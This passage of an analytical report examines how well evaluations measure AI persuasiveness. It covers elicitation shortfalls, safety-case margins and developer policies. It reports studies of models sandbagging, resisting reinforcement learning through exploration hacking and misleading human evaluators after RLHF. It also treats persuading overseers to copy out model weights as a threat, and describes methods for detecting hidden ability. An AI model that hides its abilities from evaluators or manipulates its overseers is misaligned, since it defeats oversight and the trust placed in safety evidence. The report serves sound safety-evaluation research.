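A judge trained on actual changes of attitude is more promising. Hackenburg and colleagues used one for reward-model selection in 2025. Its choices made open models more persuasive, so it must have been able to tell better replies from worse ones. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were so similar. If so, the judge would have trouble comparing prompts or training methods for the same commercial model when they produced similar text. For *I*, an evaluator also needs to estimate how many points a conversation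 will move someone, which is harder than choosing the best of 12 replies.

### What a test of single messages would miss

The 2025 experiments can illustrate the shortfall. Suppose a developer scores GPT-4.5 only on single written messages, using a judge that predicts their effect on people exactly. This assumption is generous, since no judge in the studies above comes close to that accuracy.

The true effect of a single GPT-4.5 message was about 6.9 pp. The reported advantage of conversation over a single message was 3.60 pp, or 52% of the message's effect (3.60 / 0.52 = 6.9). The table compares the message's effect with the effects of conversations with GPT-4.5 and the other models.

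| Setting | Persuasive effect (pp) | Missed by a perfect test of single messages (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, single message | 6.9 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5, conversation | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.5, conversation with reward-model selection | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| Estimated maximum, models pooled | 15.9 | 9.0 |

The test would find an effect of 6.9 points, or 43% of the estimated maximum. That is nine points less than a persuader could achieve with the best combinations of model, prompt and training in the study. The nine points aren't GPT-4.5's own shortfall, because the estimated maximum pools conversations from several models.

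The data suggest that an evaluation of GPT-4.5 alone falls at least 3.6 points short if it leaves out conversation (95% interval 2.55 to 4.65). The estimate rises to 4.9 points with reward-model selection, if the evaluator also counts what a persuader could do with extra tools. In a real internal evaluation, the judge's errors could make the gap larger or smaller.

These figures describe opinions immediately after the conversation. A month later, the advantage of conversation with GPT-4o over a single message had almost disappeared, so a test of single messages might miss much less of the lasting effect than of the immediate one.

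### The 78th and 98th percentiles

Linch reports that GPT-4o scored at the 78th percentile with OpenAI's contractors, while the Zurich accounts scored at the 98th percentile on Reddit. The gap, which Linch puts at more than a standard deviation, looks like a direct measurement of how much persuasive ability the contractor test failed to bring out. Linch takes it as some evidence that typical experiments bring out less of this ability than models have.

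The personalized version that reached the 98th percentile used a mixture of three models, so its result can't be credited to GPT-4o alone. The only version that ran entirely on GPT-4o, which was fine-tuned to match the community's style, reached the 75th percentile. That is slightly worse than GPT-4o did with OpenAI's contractors, but this comparison is equally poor because the fine-tuning may have made GPT-4o less persuasive.

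The outcomes also differed. Someone can admire an argument without changing their opinion, or award a delta to a mediocre argument that happens to address their main doubt.

The comparison groups may matter even more. OpenAI compared arguments with other arguments, while the Zurich team compared its accounts with users, ranked by how often their comments earned deltas. Users differ less than single comments do, because a user's record averages over many comments and luck partly cancels out. The same advantage therefore gives a higher percentile among users than among single comments.

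Suppose the quality of human arguments follows a normal distribution and the average AI argument is at the 78th percentile, or 0.77 standard deviations above the human average. If one-fifth of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences between writers, the standard deviation of writers' averages is √0.2, or 0.45, times that of individual arguments. Compared with writers' averages, the AI's advantage is 0.77 / 0.45 = 1.7 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 96th percentile. The one-fifth is invented, but the calculation shows that the same AI arguments could rank at the 78th percentile of individual arguments and the 96th percentile of writers.

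The Zurich accounts also had two advantages over a plain test of written arguments. A model judge chose each comment from 16 candidates, which is a legitimate form of elicitation, and the accounts could lie about who they were. A false identity probably influences someone who believes they are talking with that person more than it influences a contractor comparing two texts.

The two percentiles come from different models, outcomes, comparison groups and rules on deception, so the 20-point gap between them doesn't measure how much OpenAI's test missed. Linch may still be right that the test understated what GPT-4o could do.

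### Which omissions have a known cost?

Experiments with people have measured how much three common omissions reduce the persuasive effect. Testing single messages instead of conversations reduced it by 2.9 percentage points (pp) for GPT-4o and 3.6 pp for GPT-4.5. Using a basic prompt instead of one that asks for facts and evidence reduced it by 2.3 pp on average in the 2025 studies. Leaving out reward-model selection reduced it by 2.3 pp for open models and 0.6 pp for commercial ones.

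An evaluator can't simply add these numbers to a low score, because they came from different baselines and a prompt that helps one model can hurt another. GPT-5, for example, did worse with the information prompt than with a plain one.

One remedy is to try many prompts and keep the most persuasive one, but without human subjects, a simulated persuadee or a judge has to choose it. A simulated persuadee that rates bare repetition as more persuasive than most frontier models could easily choose the wrong prompt. Evaluators could instead use automated tests to narrow fifty prompts down to a handful, include some chosen for other reasons, and compare those in a small experiment with people.

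It is unknown how much results change when simulated persuadees replace people. The available studies report agreement, rankings and errors for individuals, but evaluators can't use these to work out how many points to add to or subtract from a simulated result. Evaluators also lack such a correction for the word games and for tests that count attempts or manipulative cues.

No one has measured what an evaluation misses by leaving out false identities, threats, large sums of money or a year of daily contact with the same assistant. A developer that assumes these omissions don't matter because no study has shown that they do is treating a lack of data as evidence that the model is safe.

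## Can human-subject results reveal a model that hides its persuasive ability?

A model that deliberately argues less well than it can could score low even in an evaluation with full conversations, good prompts and a reliable judge. An experiment with people might expose such a model, but the model could hold back there too. A low score usually has a more ordinary cause.

### Four explanations for a low score

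The model may be unable to change many minds, whatever prompts and tools the evaluator uses, or the evaluator may have failed to bring its ability out. For example, in 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI limited to human length and speed. An evaluator who tested only that version would have missed 4.2 points of the AI's effect.

A model may also refuse, either by declining to argue or by arguing the other side, as GPT-5.2 mostly did when told to promote conspiracy theories. A sandbagging model argues for the assigned position but deliberately does it badly.

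| Explanation | Internal evaluation | Experiment with people | What should raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Low | Low | Only training that teaches the model something new |
| Poor elicitation | Low | Higher, if the experiment uses better prompts or a better format | Better prompts, tools and formats |
| Refusal | Low, with few attempts to persuade | Low on average, but possibly high when the model complies | Removing the refusals |
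| Sandbagging | Low, with attempts that look sincere | High if the model holds back only in the internal evaluation, low if it holds back in both | Removing signs of a test, or training on good examples |

Refusals are the easiest to identify because they are visible in the transcripts. Poor elicitation and sandbagging are much harder to tell apart, because both can produce a low internal score alongside a large effect on people, and in both cases the model may seem to be trying.

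The two results may also disagree because the tests measure different things. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) points out that developers report several kinds of automated evaluation side by side, and that readers often take them all as measures of one ability. Akbulut and colleagues found a weak link between manipulative cues and belief change, so it would not be suspicious if a model used few such cues and still changed many beliefs.

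### Testing the same model both ways

Suppose a model can move people by 10 points but moves them by only 4 when it holds back. If it holds back only in the internal evaluation, that evaluation shows 4 points and the human-subject experiment shows 10, so the evaluator learns that the internal evaluation missed 6. If it holds back in both, both show 4, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the internal evaluation works well. If it holds back only in the human-subject experiment, the internal evaluation will seem to overstate its ability. Agreement between the two tests is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing its best.

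Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to write subtly faulty code only when a task loaded a framework commonly used for safety evaluations. The model passed about 65% of test cases without the framework and 20% with it. An evaluator who always used that framework would have seen only the lower figure.

Tests of persuasion may contain similar signs, such as a simulated persuadee that doesn't write like a person. Experiments with people also have odd features, such as instructions that assign a policy position and a stranger who is ready to discuss it. We don't know which looks more like a test to a current model. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, warn that a model's behaviour in staged scenarios may be unreliable evidence if the model is aware of the evaluation.

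A cleaner comparison would use people throughout and vary only the signs of a test. Some persuadees would talk with a model whose instructions mention a capability evaluation, and others with the same model under ordinary campaign instructions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2*σ*²(1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

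people, where *σ* is the spread in final attitudes after accounting for starting attitudes. With a spread of 12 points, as in the invented experiment at the start, a three-point difference takes about 250 people per group and a one-point difference about 2,260. Heavy sandbagging would thus be cheap to detect, and mild sandbagging expensive.

A clear difference in persuasion between the two sets of instructions would not prove that the model was hiding its ability. A model that reads about a safety test might persuade less because it becomes more careful with facts and makes fewer claims. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out hiding either, since the model might suspect a test under both sets of instructions.

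### Comparing a model with older and smaller ones

If an older model moved people by 10 points, we would expect its larger successor to manage about as much, and a far lower score would need explaining. This comparison takes little extra work because the experiment on the older model already exists. However, it gives only an expected minimum, because the result proves only what the older model could do, and its successor might really be worse at persuasion.

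The 2025 political experiments show how unreliably training compute predicts a model's persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more training compute adds 1.59 points to the effect. By the compute estimates they used, GPT-4.5 took about 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-4o, and Grok 3 about 12 times as much. The table compares the effects they found with those we would expect if only compute mattered.

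| Model | Effect found (pp) | Expected from the August 2024 GPT-4o (pp) | Expected from the March 2025 GPT-4o (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-4.5 was more persuasive than expected from one version of GPT-4o and 2.4 points less persuasive than expected from the other. Grok 3 fell short of both expectations, by 1.2 and 4.4 points. Differences in post-training are enough to explain these results, and there is no evidence that either model hid its persuasive ability. This comparison would give little reason to suspect a newer model of doing so unless it fell well over four points short.

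Post-training can also lower persuasiveness within one product line. If OpenAI had released the two versions of GPT-4o in the opposite order, persuasiveness would have dropped by 3.5 points without any sandbagging. Training a model to be briefer or more careful with facts could easily cause a similar drop.

The comparison can also miss a model that is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate the outputs of the 8-billion-parameter version. A model that hid its persuasive ability this way would score about as well as its smaller version, so it would meet the expected minimum without revealing its full ability.

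### Training a copy to persuade

A developer can also train a copy of the model to persuade and test both versions with people. If the copy does much better than the original under its best prompt, prompting missed persuasive ability that a person with access to the model could bring out. But this doesn't show whether the original was hiding the ability, needed better elicitation, or learned something new in training.

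The amount of training a model needs to improve is a useful clue to whether it was hiding an ability, because one example can hardly teach a complex skill. But the clue isn't conclusive. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of their sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved honest models too.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on persuasive text made its writing change readers' attitudes more. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political questions and measured their opinions before and after each text. The texts came from GPT-4, one of three trained versions of a small Llama model, or a neutral source.

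Dalmiere and colleagues started with a version of Llama that someone had already modified to refuse less, but it still refused an instruction to be more persuasive until they trained it on conspiracy websites. An evaluator who stopped before that training could have mistaken the refusals for inability.

Further training on persuasive arguments raised the average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a standardized effect of 0.30. The neutral text produced a change of 0.056, so the training more than doubled the model's advantage over neutral text. A final stage, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, made no detectable difference.

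The result is weak evidence of hidden ability. Dalmiere and colleagues did not test the Llama model before its conspiracy training, which taught it to write like a website, so some of the later gain may have come from relearning how to write an argument. GPT-4's personalized texts also did no better than the neutral text, which conflicts with most other experiments and suggests that something in the setup suppressed AI's effect. The study was not preregistered.

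### When persuasive replies never appear

Reward-model selection can choose only among the replies that a model writes. Suppose a share *p* of the model's replies is highly persuasive, and the software draws *k* candidates independently. The chance that at least one candidate is highly persuasive is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 5% of replies are highly persuasive, the chance that at least one candidate is highly persuasive is 46% with 12 candidates and 64% with 20. If the model writes such a reply only once in a thousand times, the chance falls to 1.2% and 2.0%. Choosing among the candidates would then rarely produce a highly persuasive reply, even with a perfect predictor of persuasiveness.

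Selection leaves the model itself unchanged, so a model that withholds good replies from it is sandbagging in the ordinary way. This becomes exploration hacking when the evaluator uses the scores for reinforcement learning. GRPO, the training method that Jang and colleagues used, compares each reply's score *R*ᵢ with the average score *R̄* of a group of replies to the same prompt:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) / *σ*,

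where *σ* is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training reinforces replies with a positive *A*ᵢ, and there are none when all the replies score the same.

According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, exploration hacking is easy when the model already knows which actions would score well and those actions are so different from its usual ones that it won't take them by accident. Persuasion seems to fit these conditions poorly. A model can't be sure which argument will persuade a stranger, and a good reply may differ from a mediocre one by a single well-chosen fact.

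Persuasion can also partly succeed, which should help the evaluator. Jang and colleagues found that models had a harder time resisting training on coding tasks, where a program can pass some tests and fail others, than on multiple-choice questions. But people's answers are much noisier than software tests, so an evaluator would need many conversations to learn which replies were slightly better.

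*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning in a simulated setting made a three-billion-parameter Llama better at persuading a larger Llama, as well as two models it had not trained with. But the smaller model had no incentive to resist the training, and the experiment did not measure human attitudes.

An evaluator can make up for missing replies by training the model on other persuaders' successful conversations. According to Redwood Research, good examples guarantee performance only up to the level of the examples or the level the model can imitate, whichever is lower. If the examples come from a persuader with an effect of 9 points and the trained model reaches 9, its full ability could still be 20.

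Even that limited guarantee may not hold for persuasion. In the one large test (Hackenburg et al., 2025), supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations made the models' claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate but didn't reliably make the models more persuasive. An evaluator who used this method on a model suspected of sandbagging and saw no gain in persuasiveness would not know whether the model lacked the ability or the examples were unhelpful.

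Small gains from reward-model selection are equally ambiguous. Commercial models gained much less than open ones, which would also happen if they had withheld their best replies. But Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation, that the commercial models' replies were less varied, fits too, and there is no reason to prefer sandbagging. The March version of GPT-4o already moved people by 11.8 points without selection, which gives little reason to think it was hiding its persuasive ability.

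Measuring how varied the replies are would not answer the question. The coding model that Jang and colleagues trained to fail wrote more varied text than the original model but still failed. Selection works only if the replies differ in quality, and a model can express weak arguments in many ways.

### What detection and retraining have recovered

Most research on detecting sandbagging uses models deliberately trained to underperform, so that researchers know what ability is hidden. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models that showed certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered these abilities without the password. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

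Later tests were harder. Taylor and colleagues ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging, and another team had to find the sandbaggers. The tasks covered reasoning, science, coding, computer security and tic-tac-toe. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team correctly classified one of the five models. They were confident that only one model was fit for release, and that model was sandbagging.

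With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, the team classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single demonstration exposed the sandbagger they had wanted to release. They ran out of time to try this on every model, but later analysis suggested that it would have caught the other sandbagger too. Training on tasks other than the one being tested did not work, so an evaluator probably can't expose hidden persuasive ability by training a model on mathematics.

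Jang and colleagues built models that could resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity questions and coding. On the biosecurity questions, one model became less accurate in the context where it had learned to underperform, even though the training rewarded accuracy. Ten steps of supervised training on good examples then raised its accuracy there from 80% to 98%. In coding, training on examples from a smaller model was enough to restore full performance.

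Jang and colleagues also detected the hidden ability without retraining the models. Another AI model distinguished the sandbaggers from models that were actually weak by reading only the finished code and a short justification. Adding a little random noise to a sandbagger's parameters temporarily improved its performance where it had been failing, but worsened its ordinary performance.

These successes may not hold for models trained to resist detection. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, tested models that withheld security flaws they had found in code. Several earlier designs revealed the flaws after repeated prompting or a little further training. It was much harder to elicit the flaws from the researchers' own model, which they had trained to resist both methods. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive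 Attack* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of testing a detector on a single sandbagging model. It uses school mathematics problems to test detectors against models built to evade them.

### Would a model do this without being told to?

The evidence that models can sandbag is stronger than the evidence that they do so of their own accord. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI scheming, describes an early study in which researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly. In another study, researchers gave a model a motive to fail without telling it to. Its goal was to advance mathematics, and it learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It did worse and wrote that it needed to underperform.

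Jang and colleagues varied how much information they gave commercial models about the models' supposed training. Models told only that they were in training mostly answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons. When the instructions also included a strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points.

In another experiment, 12 models could find the same information in files. A model judge classified 17.9% of responses as exploration hacking even when the files contained the least information. This seems to conflict with the researchers' conclusion that models do not explore-hack spontaneously, although the researchers had written the files to give the models a reason to underperform.

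### Why persuasion is a harder case

None of these experiments on sandbagging and exploration hacking tested persuasion. Most used tasks with a right answer or a clear test of success, and Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work. One demonstration can show a model how to solve a type of equation, but a conversation that changed one person's mind is a much less reliable example of how to persuade, because the same arguments may fail with the next person.

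Multiple-choice tests also allow a check that persuasion tests don't. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows it from tests that psychologists use to catch people faking an impairment. Someone guessing on a series of two-choice questions will get about half of them right, so someone who gets far fewer right must know the answers and be avoiding them. The check has limits even on multiple-choice tests, since small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

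Persuasion tests have no equivalent of the score a model would get by guessing. The closest parallel to scoring worse than guessing would be moving people away from the position the model argues for, but an honest model with clumsy arguments could do that too.

Reading a model's written reasoning may transfer better to persuasion tests. In the tests for *Propensities Please* (2026), an answer counted as sandbagged only if it was wrong and a model judge concluded from the reasoning that the mistake was deliberate. A weak argument isn't wrong in that sense, so a judge of persuasion would have to rely on the reasoning alone. That could expose a model that writes down its plan to argue badly, but not one that has learned to argue badly without mentioning it.

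## How can a safety argument use these results?

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured case, backed by evidence, that an AI system will not cause a stated harm in a stated setting. "Our model is safe" is too vague to count as one. "Our model can't talk an employee into copying its weights out of the company" is specific enough to test. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the right hardware can use them to run the model.)

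Dassanayake and colleagues describe how a developer could argue that a model used inside the company won't manipulate its staff. They worry about a model that gets employees to widen its access, reveal sensitive information or help it copy out its weights. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability, that controls would prevent an attempt from causing serious harm, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to try.

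Persuasion experiments can refute a claim that a model is unable to persuade people, but they provide little evidence about whether it would try unprompted, because the researchers told the models to persuade.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a real example of a safety argument. Its case about misaligned models (models with goals their developer didn't intend) consists of eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, which is the error a weak evaluation would cause.

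### A threshold, an estimate and a margin

To argue that a model can't manipulate people enough to matter, a developer has to decide how large an effect would matter, estimate the model's effect, and allow for what the estimate missed. Let *T* be the smallest effect that would cause the harm, *I*⁺ the upper end of the internal evaluation's confidence interval, and *m* the margin for the elicitation shortfall. The argument holds only if

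*I*⁺ + *m* < *T*.

Experiments can't supply *T*, because it depends on the harm. An average shift of a third of a point could swing a very close election but would hardly matter in a charity appeal. A developer could also cite the weak effects in everyday use when the risk is mass persuasion, but not when the risk is persuasion of employees who have to read the model's output.

Suppose a developer will accept a model if one conversation moves opinions by less than 10 points. Its internal evaluation, calibrated against people, estimates a shift of 6 points, with an interval from 5 to 7. Without a margin, the model passes easily.

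But the developer tested its previous model with both the internal evaluation, which implied 5 points (4 to 6), and an experiment with people, which found 9 (8 to 10). The evaluation missed about four points, or from two to six at the extremes of the two intervals. If it misses as much of the new model's ability, an experiment with people would find about four points more than the evaluation implies.

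| Margin (points) | Basis for the margin | Upper estimate plus margin | Below the threshold of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluation missed nothing | 7 | Yes |
| 2 | Smallest shortfall the intervals allow | 9 | Yes |
| 4 | Best estimate of the shortfall | 11 | No |
| 6 | Largest shortfall the intervals allow | 13 | No |

An evaluator trying to show that a test's scores are too low should claim only the smallest shortfall the data allow, which here is two points. A developer trying to show that a model is safe should instead allow for the largest. The model still passes with a two-point margin, but only because the developer allowed for the smallest shortfall rather than the largest.

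Even six points may be too little, because the experiment measured only what the previous model could do with the prompts and tools the researchers tried, in one conversation with a stranger. The margin for untested conditions, such as threats or a year of contact, has to be a matter of judgement.

Anthropic's policy once prescribed a sixfold buffer for its capability tests in general. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was too immature to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an organization that evaluates AI models, bases safety margins on how uncertain the results are.

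A developer can at least make the judgement easy to dispute by publishing how much the evaluation would have to miss for the argument to fail. In the invented example, that is three points or more (10 − 7 = 3). Critics could then ask whether all the untested conditions together would add that much.

### From survey volunteers to overseers

Most participants in these experiments were survey volunteers, but many safety arguments concern overseers, the people who check an AI's work. Overseers should be harder to persuade in some respects. Even a short warning about AI persuasion roughly halved attitude change, and overseers can receive much better training. Overseers also have more to lose than a volunteer who changes their mind about the monarchy, because an employee who copies out a model's weights risks their job.

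In other respects, overseers are more exposed to persuasion than the volunteers in the 2026 experiments. The volunteers could end the conversation after the second turn, but overseers have to keep reading the model's output, often for months. They may also have less knowledge than the model about the work they are checking.

Knowledge seems to offer some protection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Because these figures are relative to human persuaders, they don't show how much knowledge reduces AI's total effect.

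Much of an overseer's job is noticing false claims, and the volunteers were poor at it. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the persuadees' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Overseers have more reason to check claims and better tools to check them with. But if an overseer were no better than these volunteers at spotting false claims, and checked only the claims that sounded wrong, they would miss most of the false ones.

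*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment closer to oversight, in which human evaluators judged whether a model's output was correct. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people would rate highly. On a question-answering task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after RLHF with a reward designed for the task, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. With a general-purpose reward, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%.

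The training made the models more convincing without making them better at the task. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence, and they accepted more faulty programs, mostly with 75% confidence. A model trained on a better reward misled people far less often when it was wrong. The researchers therefore think flaws in the original rewards led the models to exploit human weaknesses.

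The models are old, and an error rate can't serve as *H*, the effect on people's attitudes. But the finding matters for safety arguments because the models became misleading through ordinary training. An evaluation that only tells a model to persuade people and then measures their opinions would not detect this.

Repeated exposure could make overseers either easier or harder to mislead. People became harder for Claude to mislead over the course of a ten-question quiz, and overseers who catch a model misleading them would probably become more suspicious too. But overseers who never catch it may come to trust it more.

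### When one success is enough

Averages work well for harms that add up across many people, such as lost votes, but they can mislead when persuading one person is enough to cause harm. An average effect of two points may mean that one person in 25 moved by fifty points and the other 24 did not move, and that one person may be able to approve a model's request for more access.

A safety argument about overseers needs to estimate how many people a model would persuade strongly enough that they act. The closest figure comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. Among people who initially opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

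If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At a 48% success rate, two attempts would give a 73% chance of at least one success, and five would give 96%. The table also shows much lower rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
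| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The 48% figure comes from volunteers who discussed British policy and had nothing to lose by changing their minds, so it is not a model's success rate against overseers. Moving from opposition to support may also take only a small shift, such as from 45 to 55 on the scale, and some people might have shifted that much after a neutral chat. The rate at which a model could get trained staff to break a security rule is probably far lower, but nobody has measured it. The lower rows of the table show why even a very low rate can be a problem if the model gets enough chances.

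The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. If an argument works on 48% of people and never works on the rest, repeating it to the same person leaves the chance of success at 48%, however many times the model tries. A failed attempt might also lead an employee to raise the alarm, which could end the attempts. But a model that learned from its failures or chose the most receptive employees could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

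The formula also shows how much evidence a claim of inability would need. To keep the chance of even one success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, *p* must be below about 1 in 19,500. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is that low would take about 58,000 independent conversations with no successes. The four 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included 18,978 conversations in total, and none of the experiments tested overseers.

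If persuading one person is enough to cause harm, a developer can't rely on experiments alone to argue that a model lacks the ability to do it. The developer also needs controls that limit what one persuaded person can do, such as requiring two people to approve risky requests. If the model has a 1% chance of persuading each of them and they decide independently, its chance of persuading both is 1 in 10,000. But if both read the same explanation from the model, the chance could be much closer to 1%. The second person should therefore work from the system's records instead of the model's explanation.

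### How developers' policies treat persuasion

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its main safety framework. The first version listed it as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The April 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas, which a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists as biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

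According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework now covers a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI must therefore think that persuasion fails at least one of these criteria.

Many experiments have measured persuasion, so it is hard to argue that it isn't measurable. The last criterion is a better reason to leave out political persuasion, since most of the change in people's opinions fades within months. But it is a poor reason to leave out the manipulation of overseers, because an employee who is persuaded to give away a model's weights can't get them back, even if they later change their mind.

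Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticized it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. That change matters for persuasion too, because further training can make a model more persuasive.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is still at an early stage. The definition doesn't specify how many points of change would count as substantial.

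Google recommends less protection against theft of the weights for a model that reached the threshold than for one that could greatly speed up AI research, because it expects that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself. Google would still require a safety case before releasing the model to the public. It also sets alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches that threshold, which serve a similar purpose to the margin *m*.

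The threshold has a large gap, however, because Google treats harmful manipulation as a misuse risk and requires these safeguards against misuse only for external release. The rule would not cover a model that manipulated Google's own staff. Google has a separate threshold for models that could get around basic oversight, but the definition of that threshold doesn't mention persuasion.

Google may also consider whether rival companies' models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. For persuasion, that could become an easy excuse for releasing a model. AI from four companies beat champion debaters on average, so each company could argue that one more persuasive model would add little risk.

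Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no persuasion threshold. In a footnote to the 2025 version, the company acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but described the capability as "not yet sufficiently understood to include" in its commitments. The thresholds in the 2026 version cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

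Manipulation appears in the recommendations for misaligned AI. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that such a system won't commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The evidence might include signs that the model doesn't tend to deceive or manipulate its users, limits on its access, and monitoring of its behaviour. This argument relies more on trustworthiness and control than on a claim that the model is unpersuasive.

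Anthropic warns that AI models that can automate research may produce much of the analysis in a safety argument and might manipulate the evidence. This concern is practical because Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. If a model can persuade the people who read such a review, its persuasiveness could weaken the argument that it is safe.

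Anthropic does assess harmful manipulation under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and other regulations. METR's template, which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a developer must always assess. Its definition covers attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, so it could include attempts to influence an AI company's own staff.

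### New models arrive before the results

Hackenburg and colleagues finished their experiments on 13 May 2026. The most recent models they tested included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. They did not test Claude Mythos 5 or the more capable, unreleased model that, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic had disclosed by 14 August.

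A developer who applies these results to a newer model has to either assume that it is about as persuasive as the tested one or increase the margin. Two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart differed by 3.5 points. In the invented example, a gain of that size would overturn the verdict if the evaluation missed it.

The delay matters most for models used inside the company that built them. Employees may work with a new model for months before its release, while outside researchers can't test it unless the developer gives them access. A safety argument about those employees therefore depends on experiments that the developer runs or allows before they start relying on the model.
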